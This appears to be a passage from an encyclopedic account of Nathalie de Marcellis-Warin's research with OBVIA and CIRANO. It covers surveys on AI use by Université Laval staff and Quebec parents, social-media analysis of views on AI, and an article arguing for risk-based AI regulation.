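Caron returned to the subject in March 2025 with Pierre-Olivier Lamarche and Nicolini in *La confiance comme levier pour le partage des renseignements personnels*. The title presents trust as the lever for sharing personal and health information. By then, Caron was a fellow of CIRANO and an associate member of Obvia, and Lamarche worked for Obvia.

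## Surveys on AI use and the case for risk-based rules, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, OBVIA announced that the FRQ had granted it 15 million dollars for its second phase, from 2023 to 2028, twice as much as it had for the first. On 26 January 2024, it presented its new research programme at HEC Montréal to nearly 200 of its researchers and to partner organisations. According to Université Laval, Langlois planned to fund new interdisciplinary teams, support young researchers, improve digital literacy and encourage the public to join debates on AI. Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's economy minister, expected the work to help officials govern AI.

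Seven scientific directorates replaced the four functions. Obvia's internal rules, the *Règles de régie interne* (2024), list directorates for research, for equity, diversity and inclusion, for governance and international collaboration, and for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys. Three more handle collaboration with public bodies, civil society and industry. The directorates and the general management make up the executive committee, which oversees the plans that the scientific committee sets.

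De Marcellis-Warin heads the directorate for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys, which continues the work she had shared with Dostie. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023) announced her appointment on 30 October. Her title of co-director reflects her place in a team of seven, and CIRANO names no one else as head of her directorate. The directorate's measurement tools include questionnaires such as the one it later designed for parents.

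OBVIA publications from August and November 2025 list her in the same post, as does her current CIRANO biography. CIRANO has revised the biography since she stopped running the centre in 2026, but it still describes her as an associate researcher at IVADO, which she now heads. The biography is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that she still holds the OBVIA post. OBVIA announced no change in her directorate when Hugo Loiseau succeeded Steve Jacob as director for collaboration with public bodies.

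### AI in the offices of Université Laval

In 2025 de Marcellis-Warin was part of a team that used an online survey and a review of existing research to study how Université Laval's administrative staff use AI. Polytechnique Montréal lists seven authors for the survey report, including Jacob (first), Mondin (second), Langlois and de Marcellis-Warin (last).

Élise Paichard, a doctoral student, carried out the review, *Intégration de l'IA dans l'administration universitaire* (Paichard, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), under Jacob's direction. One version has all seven names on the cover, while another credits only Paichard and Jacob (2025) on the cover and lists de Marcellis-Warin inside as a team member. OBVIA published the review and coordinated the project with the university's administration, but de Marcellis-Warin doesn't appear to have led it.

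The university provided Microsoft's Copilot, the research assistant Elicit Plus and, for programmers, GitHub Copilot. Paichard and colleagues thought employees were probably also using tools without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. They cited a 2024 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 46% of Canadian workers used generative AI for their work. Only 14% of those users had a private, secure platform from their employer. A survey can detect activity that a list of approved software would mostly miss, provided that employees are willing to admit to it.

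There was little research on university offices themselves. Paichard and colleagues found two case studies of ChatGPT that covered administrative staff, one based on 26 interviews in Ecuador, Chile and Costa Rica and the other on group discussions in Oman. Staff mainly used it to draft emails, official letters and reports. They said it saved time, but they worried about confidential data and about their jobs, and one employee in Oman wondered whether the role would still exist in ten years.

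A much larger Danish study, of 100,000 professionals, found that women were 20% less likely to use ChatGPT than men in the same occupation. It also included an experiment relevant to CIRANO's repeated calls for public education. Telling workers what ChatGPT could do changed their opinion of it but did not lead them to adopt it. Workers mostly attributed this to restrictions on its use and a lack of training, and few mentioned fear of losing their jobs. In the KPMG survey, by contrast, 47% of respondents said they didn't use the tools mainly because they didn't know enough about them. The two results are compatible if people need practical training and permission more than information about the benefits.

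Université Laval ran a separate survey with OBVIA, of 4,628 students and 522 teaching staff, which is easy to confuse with the staff survey. *L'intelligence artificielle au coeur de l'année universitaire* (Université Laval, 2025) reports that 56.4% of the students used generative AI. There is no sign that de Marcellis-Warin worked on that survey.

### What parents think of AI in schools

Her own directorate worked with CIRANO to survey parents for Quebec's education ministry, which wanted to know how acceptable they found AI in education (de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin, 2025). OBVIA published the results in August 2025 with financial support from the FRQ, although Polytechnique's catalogue dates the report 2026. *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire* treats acceptability as the product of perceived benefits, perceived risks, trust in the people and institutions involved, and the sources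 of information people use.

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin collected 3,264 complete responses between October and December 2024. Associations of parents' committees and of private-school parents circulated the questionnaire first, and the ministry then mentioned it in messages to school authorities. EPCAQ, the association of English-language parents' committees, told parents in its *Invitation to participate in an online survey* that participation was voluntary and unrestricted. The sample therefore consists of volunteers, many of them probably more involved in school life than the average parent, and its size doesn't correct for that. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin usually write of parents "who completed the survey", but in their conclusion they refer to Quebec's parents in general.

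Of these parents, 82.9% said they knew what AI was and 30.6% regularly used generative AI, while 21.7% had no idea what generative AI was. Half (50.1%) said they "never" or "very rarely" shared personal data, compared with 53% in the health data barometer, which counted the same two answers. Including parents who answered "rarely" raises the figure to 83.1%.

Nearly two thirds of respondents (65.3%) saw a strong benefit in using AI in schools. They cared most about spotting struggling pupils early and supporting pupils with disabilities or learning difficulties, and were less enthusiastic about live help with homework. On risk, 32.8% scored high, 61.2% medium and 5.9% low. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin made these categories by dividing each scale into equal thirds, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether benefit or risk is larger.

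The questionnaire described seven risks, including leaks of school data, career advice that ignored a child's wishes, and a faulty analysis that predicted success for a child in difficulty. For each risk, 65% to 75% of parents answered "possible" or "certain". "Possible" ranked above "moderately possible" on the scale. Parents were most often certain about the risks involving teachers. A quarter were certain that AI would harm contact between pupils and teachers, and a quarter that it would reduce teachers' autonomy and professional judgement.

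Parents trusted teachers most to keep school data secure (77.6%), followed by schools (74.4%) and government institutions (65.9%). Fewer parents (53%) trusted government to be open about how it uses the data. The summary describes this as very little trust, which is too strong for a majority.

### Did information change their minds?

The last part of the questionnaire presented two tools, a tutoring app for pupils and a dashboard that would help teachers with daily tasks and look for learning problems in the class. Parents said whether they agreed with each tool after reading its description, then again after reading about the benefits, and again after reading about the safeguards.

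| Answer | Tutoring app, first | Tutoring app, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without reservations | 24.9% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 38.5% |
| No | 16.8% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Don't know | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The information mostly reassured parents who had already agreed. The number of opponents fell by only 59 for the app and 94 for the dashboard. Opponents were much firmer than the reluctant respondents in the 2020 survey on health information, perhaps because the parents were judging a specific tool. As in that survey, repeating the question may explain some of the change.

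De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin singled out the 356 parents (10.9%) who answered no every time, for both tools. They call this group the "inflexible no" and observe that neither benefits nor safeguards convinced its members, which is true by definition. A more informative result is that two thirds of the group (67.7%) did not trust teachers, schools or government on any aspect of school data, and that almost everyone in the whole sample who trusted none of the three belonged to this group.

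Members of this group were more likely than other parents to call themselves experts on AI, although half had never used a generative tool. They were also more likely to have left education after primary or secondary school and to live outside the Montréal and Québec City areas. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin recommended investing considerably in communication and awareness for this group, but acknowledged that its caution might be legitimate. Their own figures give little reason to expect communication to work, because parents who distrust the institutions holding the data are unlikely to believe those institutions' assurances. Limits on what the tools may collect, or a right to opt out, would address the distrust more directly.

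The government has posted the study by de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin on its website. Obvia (2026) used the study's findings on trust and acceptability in an April briefing note about AI in teaching.

### The 2025 Barometer and work on employment

De Marcellis-Warin's surveys on AI began in 2018 in the CIRANO Barometer, but by 2025 the Barometer focused on other subjects. *Baromètre CIRANO 2025* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2025) reports on an online survey of 1,004 people, held between 25 and 28 August, about 57 projects and issues. The largest worries were about daily life, with 81% seeing a high or very high risk in overcrowded emergency rooms, 78% in food prices and 76% in access to affordable housing. The detailed chapters cover the economy, homelessness and immigration, and natural resources and energy, and none is about AI.

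Fewer than half of the Barometer's respondents felt able to identify disinformation, a finding that bears on public debate about technology. The Barometer is a CIRANO publication, and its acknowledgements do not mention OBVIA.

CIRANO also lists a separate "OBVIA barometer", a project of the former monitoring and surveys function on people's worries about AI and the benefits they see in it. De Marcellis-Warin, Mondin, Warin and Langlois were on its team. In a more recent project, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin again study Quebec's professionals, looking at how well they understand generative AI and how they use it, which the 2021 survey of professionals was too early to cover. CIRANO does not attribute the new project to OBVIA.

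In 2024 de Marcellis-Warin and É. Gingras wrote *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), a report on the effects of AI on work and employment. Polytechnique Montréal's entry for the report lists neither a publisher nor OBVIA, so it does not establish that OBVIA was involved. Other people have studied the subject for OBVIA. In May 2026 it summarised what it called the first large Quebec survey on AI at work, which a committee under OBVIA had led (Obvia, 2026).

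De Marcellis-Warin's work on AI in finance is easier to connect with OBVIA. When CIRANO announced her appointment in 2023, it listed a project on AI and sustainable finance among its staff's contributions to OBVIA's research. A project of that name examines how AI affects the way companies' environmental, social and governance performance is assessed and communicated. She worked on it with Morales and Khalaf, who had also contributed to the 2021 report on AI in finance.

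### Combining surveys with social media

Surveys cover only the questions researchers choose, so de Marcellis-Warin has also long studied Twitter, now X, to see what people bring up themselves. In 2017, she, Sanger and Warin published a network analysis of Twitter conversations about finance. In 2023, she and other co-authors used natural language processing, software that analyses text, to study posts about companies' environmental and social conduct.

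She applied this approach to AI with Kouloukoui and Warin in "Balancing risks and benefits", a 2025 article in *AI & Society*. It examines public perceptions of AI through traditional surveys and social media. The three also released replication data for the article and described a large dataset of tweets about AI in a separate article. Polytechnique Montréal's entries for these works do not mention OBVIA.

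The case for using both surveys and posts is that they have different weaknesses. A well-drawn survey sample can represent a population, but respondents may be asked about something they have never considered or given a confusing definition, as in the 2018 Barometer. Posts show which subjects people raise unprompted and how quickly attention shifts. But they come only from people who choose to post, one person can write hundreds, and some accounts belong to companies or are automated. Software that sorts posts into favourable and hostile can also misread irony.

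Collecting more tweets would not make the people who write them more representative of the public. In the survey of parents, only 19.5% turned to social networks with questions about education, so posts there would probably be a poor guide to what parents think of AI in schools. If a survey and a collection of posts agree, the result is more convincing than either alone. If they disagree, they may have reached different people, or the survey may have measured considered opinions while the posts recorded passing reactions, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that the public is divided.

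### Rules that follow risk

In *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques*, published in the *Revue économique*, de Marcellis-Warin and the economists Frédéric Marty and Thierry Warin (2025) ask whether the European Union's AI Act suits advanced forms of AI, among which they include generative AI and "conscious" AI. CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025) summarises their proposal as risk-based regulation, in which riskier applications face stricter requirements. The aim is to protect people without holding back harmless uses.

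De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues start their economic argument from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious danger. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how likely each outcome is. A new technology may have no reliable estimate, and waiting for one can be very harmful if the damage is irreversible. They therefore consider precaution crucial for potential catastrophes.

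They also draw on the economics of law, which studies how rules change people's incentives, and conclude that regulation should combine *ex ante* and *ex post* rules. *Ex ante* rules apply before anyone is harmed, for example by requiring tests before a product goes on sale. *Ex post* rules, such as liability for damage, apply afterwards. Testing every product in advance would burden harmless ones, and liability is of little use when the harm is too great for any company to repair.

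The two tools in the parents survey illustrate the difference. A tutoring app that explains fractions badly wastes an evening, and a teacher can correct the mistake. If a dashboard wrongly reports that a struggling child is doing well, that child may miss months of help. Under proportionate rules, the dashboard would need more testing before schools used it, parents would be able to challenge its results, and schools would have to correct errors. The ethical concerns CIRANO lists also arise here. Someone has to be accountable for the error, the dashboard should work equally well for different groups of pupils, and parents have to find it acceptable.

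Parents were most certain about harm to teachers' autonomy and teachers' contact with pupils. A regulator classifying risks could easily overlook these harms if it looked only for injuries to individual children. Surveys like de Marcellis-Warin's can help regulators decide which harms to consider, but they don't measure how likely those harms are. Rules whose strictness depended only on public worry would reflect perceived rather than actual risk.

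The main difficulty with any risk-based system is defining the risk classes and keeping them current. The same chatbot can draft a thank-you letter or rank job applicants, so the risk depends on the use as much as on the software. Uses also change quickly, and a classification based on what Quebec's professionals expected of AI in the 2021 study would have been out of date as soon as chatbots reached the public.

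De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin insist on flexible rules, which is a partial answer. Regulators could move an application to a stricter class as evidence accumulated, and liability would cover some of the harms they did not foresee. But companies need to know which rules will apply before they invest, and frequent reclassification makes that harder. Flexibility also helps least with catastrophic risks, because a regulator may not get a second chance to choose the right class.

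The article is academic work rather than an OBVIA report. Its listing shows de Marcellis-Warin and Warin as affiliated with CIRANO and Marty with a research group in Nice, and CIRANO's announcement does not mention OBVIA.
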